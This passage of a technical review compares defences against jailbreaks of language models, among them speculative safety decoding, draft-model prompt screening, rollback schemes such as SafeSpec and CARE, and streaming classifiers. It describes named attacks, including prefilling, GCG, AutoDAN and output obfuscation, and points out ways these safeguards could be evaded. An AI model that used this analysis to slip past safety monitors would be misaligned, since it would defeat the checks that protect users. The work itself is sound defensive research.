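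The schemes also differ in which tokens they consider. The intersection scheme, like SafeDecoding, collects tokens that rank high in both models until it has ten. This can exclude a token that the target strongly prefers but TinyLlama ranks low, such as the right next step in a calculation. When none of the target's top few tokens make the shared list, SSD falls back on the target's top ten. The union scheme takes the top ten from each model. A successful jailbreak can push "Sorry" out of the target's top ten, but the union still includes it if TinyLlama has it in its top ten.

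#### The match ratio

SSD chooses between the schemes using the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the composite accepted. It divides the answer into bins of seven tokens and computes the ratio at the end of each bin. It starts with the intersection scheme and a threshold of 0.6. If the ratio is above the threshold, SSD uses the intersection scheme for the next seven tokens, and if it is below, SSD uses the union scheme.

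At a threshold of 0.6, a seven-token bin needs at least five matches to count as safe. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and the composite accepts six of TinyLlama's first seven tokens. The ratio is 6/7 ≈ 0.86, so SSD stays with the intersection scheme. Suppose instead that the user sends a jailbreak, and the target begins to comply while TinyLlama keeps proposing a refusal. If only two of the seven tokens match, the ratio is 2/7 ≈ 0.29, and SSD switches to the union scheme.

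SSD may have generated seven tokens of a harmful answer before it reacts, so TinyLlama must be able to refuse mid-answer. An expert trained only to open with a refusal would be of little use. Once SSD switches to the union scheme, the composite depends so heavily on TinyLlama that most drafts should match again, and SSD then returns to the intersection scheme. By that point the text contains the start of a refusal, which the target will probably continue.

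The two models' predictions converge as an answer gets longer, so SSD lowers the threshold by 0.1 after every bin in which the scheme stays the same, and resets it to 0.6 when the scheme changes. This protects long, harmless answers, but it also weakens the check quickly. After four bins without a change, or 28 tokens, the threshold is 0.2, and a bin with two matches out of seven no longer triggers the union scheme. After six, the threshold is zero, and at most a bin with no matches could trigger it. SSD therefore protects mainly against answers that turn harmful early, much like SecDecoding, whose strength also fades.

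The pseudocode in the SSD paper's appendix has the comparison backwards, so a low ratio wrongly selects the intersection scheme. The main text and the illustration show the comparison correctly.

### How well SSD works

Wang and colleagues tested prefilling attacks on 330 harmful instructions, supplying the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by another language model, Qwen-max. "Direct tuning" means training the target itself on the examples that TinyLlama learned from.

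| Target | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | None | 33.03% | 34.24% | 34.55% |
| | SafeDecoding | 33.94% | 34.55% | 33.33% |
| | Direct tuning | 1.20% | 4.50% | 10.00% |
| | SSD | 3.64% | 5.76% | 9.70% |
| Llama2-13B | None | 25.15% | 32.42% | 27.88% |
| | SafeDecoding | 25.15% | 30.61% | 30.30% |
| | SSD | 3.33% | 5.45% | 8.18% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.18% | 68.79% | 65.76% |
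| | SafeDecoding | 64.55% | 68.79% | 65.15% |
| | Direct tuning | 20.61% | 26.67% | 25.45% |
| | SSD | 10.91% | 10.30% | 14.55% |

SafeDecoding had almost no effect here, because a prefilling attack starts the model past the opening of the response, and the opening is where SafeDecoding's expert learned to refuse. SSD came close to direct tuning on Llama2-7B and did better on Vicuna.

Kadadekar used these results to check that the temperature-zero study could detect a real change. On Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, ordinary speculative decoding shifted AdvBench refusals by at most 0.024, while SSD's effect on prefilling attacks ranged from 0.53 to 1.30.

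SafeDecoding was stronger than SSD against attacks that let the model write the opening of its response. On Vicuna, SSD cut the success rate of PAIR from 80% to 18%, of GCG from 86% to 10% and of DeepInception from 58% to 8%. SafeDecoding cut them to 4%, 0% and 0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that SSD did worse because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. Since the two defences cover different weaknesses, a prefilling test alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

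SSD's main results give an attack success rate of 5.76% for Llama2-7B with 20 prefilled tokens, but a later table that varies the strength settings gives 4.50% for what appears to be the same setup. The 4.50% looks like a copying error, because it and the harm score beside it are identical to those for direct tuning in the main results. It makes the union scheme's default α of 0.8 look like the best choice, but with 5.76% in its place, the success rate falls steadily from 6.36% to 5.15% as α rises from 0.6 to 2.

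Raising the intersection scheme's α from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives the safer model more weight, had the opposite effect and increased the success rate of prefilling attacks to 8.18%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a composite closer to TinyLlama accepts more of its drafts, which raises the match ratio and hides some of the disagreement that should trigger the union scheme.

#### False refusals and lost ability

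XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. Without a defence, Llama2-7B refused 20.0% of them, according to a language-model judge. SSD raised that only to 20.8%, while SafeDecoding raised it to 28.4% and direct tuning to 29.6%. Counting refusal phrases instead gives higher rates for every method (30.4% for SSD and 65.6% for SafeDecoding), but SSD still adds the fewest refusals. Wang and colleagues ran this test only on Llama2-7B, which was already overcautious.

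SSD lowered mathematics scores more than general conversation scores, which barely moved on these three models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama2-13B fell from 32.3% to 26.5% with SSD, a loss of almost a fifth of its score. With SafeDecoding, whose expert is as large as the target, it scored 31.5%. Llama2-7B lost 2.2 points with SSD, and Vicuna lost about the same. The paper describes usefulness as largely intact, which is fair for general conversation but not for GSM8K.

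The match ratio measures disagreement, and two models can disagree for reasons unrelated to danger. If TinyLlama keeps proposing wrong steps in a calculation, few of its drafts match, the ratio falls, and SSD may switch to the union scheme. That would give TinyLlama most of the weight where it is least reliable, which would help explain why the loss was greatest on the most capable of the three targets.

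Tests on a newer target, Llama-3.1-8B, show the same trade-off. With a tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the drafter, prefilling attacks succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, down from 47% to 50%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.2%, and the average helpfulness rating fell from 4.23 to 3.93 out of 5. Direct tuning stopped slightly more attacks but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 10.3%, so SSD was the better option for this model.

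SSD also generated tokens faster than the undefended target. The largest target tested was Llama2-13B, because the researchers lacked the hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model. A bigger gap in ability between the draft and target models should make them disagree more often on harmless prompts, so a team with a much larger target would have to measure the match ratio on its own harmless traffic before trusting a threshold of 0.6.

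### Screening prompts with draft answers

A small model can also help before the target model starts writing. A classifier that sees only the prompt misses many disguised requests. Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, caught 71.6% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B. A classifier has more evidence when it also reads the answer, but the target must first generate the whole answer.

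*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges answers to a prompt without running the target model. A very small model writes 20 answers, and Llama Guard 2 labels each one. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the answers (at least four) are unsafe. Otherwise the target responds as usual, with no further check. Users never see the draft answers.

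Because the small model's tokens never enter the target's answer, the two models don't need a shared vocabulary. The operator doesn't need access to the target's probabilities either, so the method could protect a commercial model that returns only text.

Unlike SSD, which needs a drafter that resists jailbreaks, this method needs one that is vulnerable to them. Cai and colleagues chose OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which each have fewer than 140 million parameters. SmolLM2, the newer version, responded to far fewer of the attacks. Cai and colleagues say that refusals by the small model also count as warning signs, but their formula for blocking a prompt includes only the answers labelled unsafe.

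#### Whether attacks carry over to small models

The approach depends on transfer, the tendency of a jailbreak made for one model to work on another. Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and ran them on six small ones. Their transfer rate is the share of small-model answers that are unsafe when the large model's answer is also unsafe. The rate reached 0.88 for GCG prompts in the most susceptible pairs of models. For AutoDAN prompts, it peaked at 0.53 but was mostly below 0.2. AutoDAN prompts made for Phi-3-medium hardly transferred.

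Transfer also varied with the subject. Prompts about hacking and violence carried over most often, and those about fraud, drugs and cyberbullying less often. The source model also made a large difference within a subject. Violent prompts made for Llama-3-70B or Phi-3-medium worked on the two chosen small models 70% to 90% of the time, but those made for Qwen1.5-72B often worked less than 20% of the time.

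Cai and colleagues argue that transfer doesn't have to be reliable. Harmless prompts almost never lead a small model to write something unsafe, so even one unsafe answer in 20 is suspicious. However, their system blocks a prompt only if at least four of the 20 answers are unsafe. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the prompt 59% of the time, but at a 10% chance it would block it only 13% of the time.

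Lowering the threshold for blocking a prompt to one unsafe answer catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate users. At any higher threshold, writing more draft answers makes little difference.

The results follow the pattern of attack transfer. Compared with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompt alone, the method using OPT-125M let through 57% fewer GCG attacks on average, but only 7.74% fewer AutoDAN attacks. The headline average of 32.4% combines these two very different results. Compared with Llama Guard 2 checking the target's complete answer, the method let through 17.38% fewer attacks on average, but the standard deviation was 44.65 points, so it did worse in some tests.

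Accuracy on harmless prompts is 98% in the main results, the same as for Llama Guard 2 alone. In the appendix, accuracy rises with the threshold and reaches 95% at 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with 98% at the default of 0.15. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how the method handles harmless questions that sound dangerous. A team that wants to use the method should first test it on such questions, with XSTest or something similar.

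The system rejected harmful prompts in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. A check that waited for the target model's full answer took up to 334 seconds with the slowest target. A classifier that reads the answer as it streams would also avoid much of that wait, but Cai and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

They discuss an attacker who optimises a prompt to work on the target and fail on the small model, but they didn't test such an attack. They argue that this search is difficult when the two models split text into different tokens. That argument applies to attacks like GCG, which use gradients to adjust individual tokens, but much less to prompts that people or other language models write. The AutoDAN results already include attacks that work on the target but rarely on the small model, although nobody designed them to evade this check. The check could also miss a request that is too complicated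 for a model of 125 million parameters to follow, because the small model's draft answers may contain nothing harmful even when the target's answer would be dangerous.

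## Scoring candidate text and rolling back when it is unsafe

The defences above rely on a second model's behaviour, either by mixing its probabilities into the answer or by examining its drafts. Another approach lets the ordinary models propose text and scores each proposal before adding it to the answer. The score can come from the target model's hidden state, and the proposal can be a single token or a whole reasoning step.

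### Choosing among candidate tokens

RDS, the method in *Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025), works one token at a time. It uses a very small classifier trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The classifier takes the target model's last-layer hidden state, subtracts the average over the training requests, and keeps only a few principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. The score is a weighted sum of these components, and training raises it for harmful requests and lowers it for harmless ones.

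During generation, RDS takes the target's k most probable next tokens, estimates the hidden state that would follow each one, and picks the token with the highest score. Although high scores mark harmful requests, picking the highest score favours refusal. Zeng and colleagues found that, after a harmful request, the opening tokens of a refusal scored higher than those of a compliant answer. The score seems to reflect whether the model is treating the request as harmful, as it does when it is about to refuse. The paper sometimes describes RDS as preferring the less harmful token, and a developer who took that to mean the lowest-scoring token would make the model more likely to comply.

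RDS picks from the top k tokens without using their probabilities. If none of them is a refusal token, it cannot pick one, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

Running the full target model to get a hidden state for every candidate token cut Vicuna-7B's generation speed from 42 to 21 tokens per second. RDS therefore uses EAGLE's drafting head, which predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a candidate token. With the head, Vicuna-7B reached 73 tokens per second, and the five models tested ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as they did without the defense.

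Zeng and colleagues call this speculative decoding, but they describe drafting without verification. In their equations, the target model processes the request, the small head generates the answer from there, and the target never checks it. The output is therefore not guaranteed to follow the target's distribution. Quality fell slightly on Just-Eval, from 4.49 to 4.38 for Vicuna-13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 for Llama 2.

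The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks, and how often it refused XSTest's harmless questions.

| Model | Complied: no defence | SafeDecoding | RDS | Refused XSTest: no defence | SafeDecoding | RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 42.3% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 4% | 64% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 28.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 20% | 72% | 12% |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 60% | 12% |
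| Llama2-7B | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 96% | 64% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 64% | 12% |

RDS is only slightly safer than SafeDecoding here, but it adds no refusals of harmless questions. The classifier's accuracy can't fully explain this. On XSTest, the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one is only 65% to 89%, compared with 99% or more on the other test sets. When a question is harmless, the shortlist probably seldom includes a refusal, so even a poor classifier has few chances to pick one.

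The paper presents RDS as a defence against jailbreaks, but these tests used harmful requests without jailbreaks. A jailbreak could push refusals off the shortlist or make the hidden state look harmless, and these results don't show how well RDS would work then.

### Taking back text that has gone wrong

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best way to steal a car. The model defended by RDS starts as if to explain, then ends the sentence by calling theft "not advisable". RDS can make the rest of an answer safer, but it can't remove what the model has already written.

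In *RAIN* (2023), an early rollback method, an unmodified model searches through short runs of tokens and rewinds when one leads to unsafe text. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods only refine what the model is already inclined to write, which helps to preserve its abilities. Resampling therefore works only if the model would sometimes write something safe.

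A model can also learn to roll itself back. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to emit a special token that cancels its answer so far, which cut unsafe responses from 6.1% to 1.5%. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more efficient signal: the model outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to delete. Both approaches require retraining the target model.

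*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the target model unchanged and uses a separate guard model to detect unsafe text. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the system discards the hidden tokens, restores the target model's earlier state and tries again, up to five times.

They compared this with steering every token by contrasting the model with a deliberately unsafe one. On Qwen2.5-7B, constant steering cut harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the answers almost never beat GPT-4o's in a quality comparison. Steering only after an alarm cut them to 4.57%, and the answers won about half of the comparisons. Most of the loss in quality came from steering answers that needed no correction.

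### How SafeSpec checks a drafted step

SafeSpec builds rollback into speculative generation. The draft model writes a whole step, such as a line of reasoning, and the target model judges it. In the main tests, Xu and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draft for Qwen3-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Both target models write out their reasoning before they answer.

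The target reads the conversation so far, the drafted step, and an instruction to rate the step's correctness from 0 to 9. This single pass provides two scores:

- The quality score is the digit that the target considers most probable.
- The safety score comes from the target's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the drafted step. The model reads from left to right, so the rating instruction that follows can't affect this state. A two-layer network, the safety head, converts it into a number from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

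On Qwen3-32B the head has about 13 million parameters, less than 0.05% of the model's size.

A step that scores at least 0.4 on the safety check moves on to the quality check, where it needs a 9. If it scores lower than 9, the target model writes a replacement. Xu and colleagues describe no safety check on this replacement, so a problem in it might go unnoticed until the system scores the next step.

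If the safety score is below 0.4, the system deletes the step and inserts a reflection prompt into the model's text. The prompt begins with "Wait" and instructs the model to check whether the text could be harmful and, if so, to refuse. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, the target model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score. A limit on retries prevents endless loops. The selection rule sets no minimum score, so if all 20 alternatives are unsafe, the least unsafe one still goes into the answer.

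Like other relaxed acceptance rules, this scheme can keep drafted text that the target model would not have written, which can weaken safety. SpecReason, the earlier method from which SafeSpec takes its quality check, has no safety head. Attacks on the DeepSeek model succeeded 57% of the time with SpecReason, compared with 50% under exact speculative decoding and 51% without speculation.

Xu and colleagues trained the head on answers from both the draft and target models. The prompts were 511 harmful requests from AdvBench, 520 more that they wrapped in DeepInception's nested stories, and 50 harmless questions from XSTest. They split each answer at line breaks and built progressively longer prefixes, so that the head would learn to judge each step in context. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier, labelled every prefix as safe or unsafe. The researchers balanced the two labels and trained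 only the head, leaving the target's weights frozen.

The head learns to imitate Qwen3Guard, including its mistakes. None of the test requests appeared in training, but the head had seen DeepInception's format, so that attack doesn't test how the head handles unfamiliar jailbreaks. Every harmless training question also came from XSTest, which may make the over-refusal results look better than they should.

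The choice of layer mattered little beyond the early layers. On Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the average ASR was 15% to 16% with heads that read layer 4 or 8, and 4% to 7% with heads that read layer 16 or later.

### The arithmetic of resampling

SafeSpec's recovery step assumes that a jailbreak makes safe continuations unlikely but not impossible. If each sample is safe with probability p, all K samples are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of getting at least one safe sample is therefore

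1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each sample independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K samples succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 20, this is about 18% at p = 0.01, 64% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.20. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.20 therefore reduces the number of samples needed to reach 99% from 90 to about 20. The rollback and the reflection prompt are both meant to raise p.

The formula assumes that draws are independent and have the same p. This holds for random samples from a single context, but p varies between attacks, and using the average overstates how well resampling works. If p is 0.4 for half of the attacks and zero for the rest, the average is 0.2. With 20 samples, the formula then gives a 99% success rate, but resampling would work against only half of the attacks.

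Hu and colleagues observed a similar limit in CARE. When they held back 20 tokens in a buffer, extra retries lowered the harmful response rate to about 4.5% and then stopped helping, even with up to 28 allowed. Larger buffers, which let the system roll back further, reduced the rate to about 1%. Some answers had apparently gone so wrong that rolling back 20 tokens was unlikely to make them safe.

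"Safe" in the formula also means only that the head scores the sample at least 0.4, so drawing more samples gives the head more chances to pass a harmful one. If it wrongly passes 2% of harmful samples, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 harmful samples is 33%. This is most dangerous when genuinely safe samples are rare, because the highest-scoring candidate may then be a harmful one that the head scored too high.

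### Seven attacks on two reasoning models

Xu and colleagues tested SafeSpec against seven attacks and retested SafeDecoding and SecDecoding on the same models. ABJ presents a harmful request as an analysis task, and CodeChameleon hides it in code or a cipher. ReNeLLM and DeepInception wrap it in a fictional or role-playing scenario, while Attention Shifting is meant to disrupt the model's attention patterns. Mousetrap and H-CoT target the model's written reasoning with logical traps or deceptive intermediate steps. H-CoT came with 50 ready-made prompts, and the other attacks started from 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The table gives attack success rates, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last row.

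| | Qwen3-32B: no defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | SafeSpec | DeepSeek-70B: no defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | SafeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Shifting | 55% | 46% | 6% | 5% | 48% | 0% | 53% | 9% |
| CodeChameleon | 64% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 57% | 28% | 63% | 14% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 44% | 57% | 4% | 19% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| ABJ | 70% | 35% | 15% | 1% | 62% | 0% | 57% | 2% |
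| ReNeLLM | 62% | 0% | 4% | 13% | 42% | 2% | 46% | 9% |
| Mousetrap | 57% | 13% | 6% | 9% | 80% | 0% | 74% | 7% |
| H-CoT | 86% | 80% | 62% | 8% | 46% | 30% | 66% | 6% |
| Average ASR | 65% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 51% | 9% | 53% | 7% |
| Over-refusal | 1% | 20% | 42% | 10% | 3% | 16% | 3% | 12% |

SafeSpec is the most consistent of the three defences, and no attack succeeds against it more than 14% of the time on either model. It leads clearly on Qwen3. On the DeepSeek model, SafeDecoding is only two points behind on average and stops five of the seven attacks almost completely, so the two defences are much closer there than in the headline comparison.

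The steering methods did much worse on Qwen3 than in their original tests. DeepInception, which SafeDecoding had stopped entirely on Vicuna, succeeded 44% of the time. This may be because reasoning models start by thinking about the request, so steering the first two tokens no longer determines whether the answer opens with an apology or "Sure". But the DeepSeek model also reasons first, and SafeDecoding worked well there, so this can't be the whole explanation.

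SecDecoding had almost no effect on the DeepSeek model. The model's over-refusal rate also stayed at 3%, which suggests that the correction barely changed its output. The pair of small models may have been poorly set up for this target, so the result is weak evidence against SecDecoding in general.

Xu and colleagues don't name the judge that decided whether an attack succeeded. They also didn't test an attack designed to evade the safety head.

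### What happens without each part

The researchers then removed parts of SafeSpec one at a time. They also tested a version that ends the answer with a refusal at the first alarm.

| Version | Qwen3-32B: ASR | Over-refusal | DeepSeek-70B: ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| One sample instead of 20 | 27% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| No reflection prompt | 44% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
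| Stop at the first alarm | 1% | 73% | 2% | 64% |

The paper reports 27% for the single-sample version on Qwen3, but the seven individual rates average 22%. With either figure, the reflection prompt contributes more than the extra samples. Without it, 20 samples lowered the ASR on Qwen3 only from SpecReason's 67% to 44%. If p were the same for every attack, this drop would imply p ≈ 0.02. CARE's results show the same pattern. Plain resampling after a rollback left 10.06% of responses harmful, compared with 4.53% when the model first criticised its own answer.

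With the reflection prompt, even a single sample per alarm stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded under SpecReason. At that rate, the formula predicts that 20 samples per alarm would stop almost every attack, but 7% of attacks still succeeded with 20. Missed detections explain little of this gap, because only 1% of attacks succeeded when generation stopped at the first alarm. In about 6% of attacks, the head therefore appears to have raised an alarm, but the recovery still ended in a harmful answer.

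### Noisy alarms and the case for stopping

An over-refusal rate of 73% means the head raises false alarms on most of XSTest's harmless questions. Much of this comes from checking every step. If each step of a harmless answer had an independent 6% chance of a false alarm, a 20-step answer would have at least one 71% of the time. A detector that looks accurate on single steps can therefore be useless for stopping generation automatically. False alarms do less harm with rollback, because the model can still go on to answer.

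The exact figure is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues elsewhere report an average of 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt. If 73% of prompts had triggered at least one alarm, the average would be at least 0.73. The two numbers can't both come from the same head under the same conditions unless the model itself produced many of the refusals. That is unlikely, since it refused only 1% of these questions without a defence.

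The comparison also puts stopping at a disadvantage, since it appears to use the threshold of 0.4 that Xu and colleagues set for rollback. A false rollback does much less harm than a false stop, so a system that only stops should wait for stronger evidence. It can also use a better detector. When Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small standalone classifier, checked each complete answer once and replaced unsafe ones with a refusal, the ASR on Qwen3 was 2% and over-refusal was 22%. This ASR is lower than SafeSpec's, but over-refusal is 12 points higher.

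Whether to stop or roll back depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a wrongful refusal. On Qwen3, stopping at the first alarm prevented about 6 more harmful answers per 100 attacks than full SafeSpec, but refused 63 more of every 100 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. If attacks and such questions are equally common, stopping is better only when one harmful answer is worse than about ten wrongful refusals. That is plainly true of help with a biological weapon but not of a rude joke. An operator could stop on alarms in the most dangerous subjects and roll back elsewhere, but this needs a detector that identifies the subject, and SafeSpec's head outputs only a single score.

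Stopping is also the only option once the user has seen the unsafe text, because deleting it from the model's context can't undo that. It is a sensible last resort when recovery fails, too. SafeSpec could end the answer when none of its 20 candidates reaches a score of 0.4. This small change might prevent some of the remaining harmful answers, and it wouldn't end any answer in which the model recovers from a false alarm.

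## Running a separate classifier on the answer as it streams

A streaming guard is a classifier that reads an answer while the target model is still writing it, and stops the answer if it becomes harmful. Unlike SafeSpec's safety head, most streaming guards use only the text, so an operator can use one guard with several target models and replace it without changing them. The main difficulty is accuracy, because a guard that can only stop the answer needs much steadier scores than those of SafeSpec's head, which raised too many false alarms to end answers on its own.

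### Training on unfinished answers

Ordinary safety classifiers learn from complete answers and do badly on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to classify complete answers, then ran it on each answer as it was generated. It caught 98.4% of the harmful answers, but only 67.9% of the answers it stopped were harmful.

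Flagging every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the response, would have given almost the same figures. Of the 12,837 harmful responses in the dataset, 12,677 (98.8%) came from harmful prompts. Those prompts also led to 6,091 harmless responses, so 67.5% of the flags would have been correct. This suggests that the classifier reacted to the subject of the exchange, which shows in the first few words, rather than to what the response said about it.

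Anthropic designed its output classifier from the start to work on partial answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained it to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not write. The chemical-weapons version, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are meant to limit over-refusal by showing the classifier harmless text close to the forbidden subject.

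A language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse then writes queries in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. The researchers also add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If the threat changes, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

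Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, and nobody marks where the harm begins. The classifier is a language model with a value head, a linear layer that produces a score at every token. The sigmoid function σ converts the score z into a probability p. For an answer of T tokens with label y, the training loss is

λ · L_next-token + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first T′ tokens)), summed over T′ = 1, …, T.

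The first term, weighted by λ, keeps training the model on ordinary text prediction. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. At every position, the classifier has to predict the label of the whole answer from the part it has read, so its score at the tenth token is a forecast for the whole answer rather than that token alone.

Forecasting whether an answer will become harmful can lead a guard to stop harmless answers if a single high score ends the answer for good. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one are equally likely and share a harmless opening, and only their later tokens show which is which. The best forecast during the opening is 0.5, so a guard with a threshold of 0.4 would stop both answers.

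Sharma and colleagues therefore also train on the cumulative maximum, the highest probability the classifier has given so far. This matches how the guard is used, since a stop cannot be undone. In the example, let s be the score during the opening. The harmful answer contributes n × −log s to the loss, and its later tokens add almost nothing once the score rises to 1. The harmless answer contributes (n + m) × −log(1 − s), because its maximum can never fall below s. The total is lowest at s = n/(2n + m). With a 20-token opening and 60 tokens to follow, the best opening score drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so the classifier learns to keep its score low until it has seen more of the answer.

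The maximum has a drawback in training. Only the highest-scoring token receives a learning signal, which can make training unstable. The researchers start with the ordinary probability and blend in the maximum:

p = (1 − ω) · σ(z) + ω · (highest σ(z) so far).

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### Reading the answer together with the question

The 2025 output classifier read only the answer, and a separate input classifier read only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. In output obfuscation, the prompt gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous substances, so the answer can look harmless when read without the prompt. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful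 request through a longer harmless text, and the model puts them together.

Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this by training the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. But that classifier had to recognise the code before the model used it.

Disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output. The gap between those two scores worries Cunningham and colleagues more than the drop reassures them, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

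The exchange classifier reads the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens, keeping the prompt in context throughout. It reuses stored computation from the earlier text, so each batch adds only the work for its own tokens. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when also given the answer. It is more likely to catch reconstruction attacks because the fragments often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

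Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query with the exchange classifier as with the older pair of classifiers, although the newer rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. The two systems also differ in both the context provided and the model used to classify answers. The older system used a smaller model, while the exchange classifier is a tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, so some of the improvement may come from the more capable model.

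### Labelling individual tokens

Anthropic's method infers where harm begins from labels on whole answers. Labeling the harmful tokens directly is difficult because people rarely agree on which word in a harmful paragraph is harmful.

Li and colleagues used this approach in their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). To label harmful words, they first looked for words to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave very different probabilities, and then tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels, so they had a language model label each sentence and a grammar tool mark every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful ones. These labels are crude, because even "kitchen" counts as a harmful word if it appears in a harmful sentence. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,000 prompts with answers.

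During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and a penalty applies when it finds the answer harmful but no token has a high score. This makes the token scores partly reflect the whole answer. The operator discards the second scorer after training. In use, SCM ends the answer once it has flagged k tokens. As Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful answers stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%.

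F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. On FineHarm's own test set, the 7-billion-parameter SCM had an F1 of 97.2 for harmful answers, compared with 80.3 for the same base model trained only on complete answers. SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. But in *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran SCM on answers from three other test sets and measured a lower average F1 of 74.5.

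The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, which adds two small heads to a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the user's prompt and the other classifies every token of the answer. The Qwen team derived the token labels automatically from labels on whole answers. The guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and rates text as safe, controversial or unsafe.

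The middle rating, "controversial", exists because the definition of harmful varies between test sets. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and this choice can matter more than the size of the model. On Aegis, whose labels are strict, the 8-billion-parameter whole-text version of Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

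*Kelp* (2025) presents a guard that, much like a probe, reads the target model's internal activations instead of its text. The guard has only 20 million trainable parameters, and its training loss encodes the expectation that an answer starts harmless and then turns harmful. Fang and colleagues measured its average F1 at 73.2 on the same three sets of answers, slightly below SCM's.

They also checked whether token-level guards stop answers at the right moment, using 300 answers in which human annotators had marked the first harmful token. SCM and the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to keywords. SCM's 18% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because some of those early stops probably came before the answer contained any harm. A premature stop counts as a success if the answer later turns harmful, but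 the same overreaction causes false alarms on harmless answers.

### A sentence that turns harmless

Suppose a user asks about household dangers to pets, and the model writes "Many owners poison their dogs by accident, often with chocolate." The scores below are invented. The last column averages the four most recent scores, or all the scores so far if there are fewer than four.

| Token | Score | Average of last four |
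|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| owners | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| poison | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| their | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| dogs | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| by | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| accident | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| , | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| often | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| with | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| chocolate | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| . | 0.03 | 0.08 |

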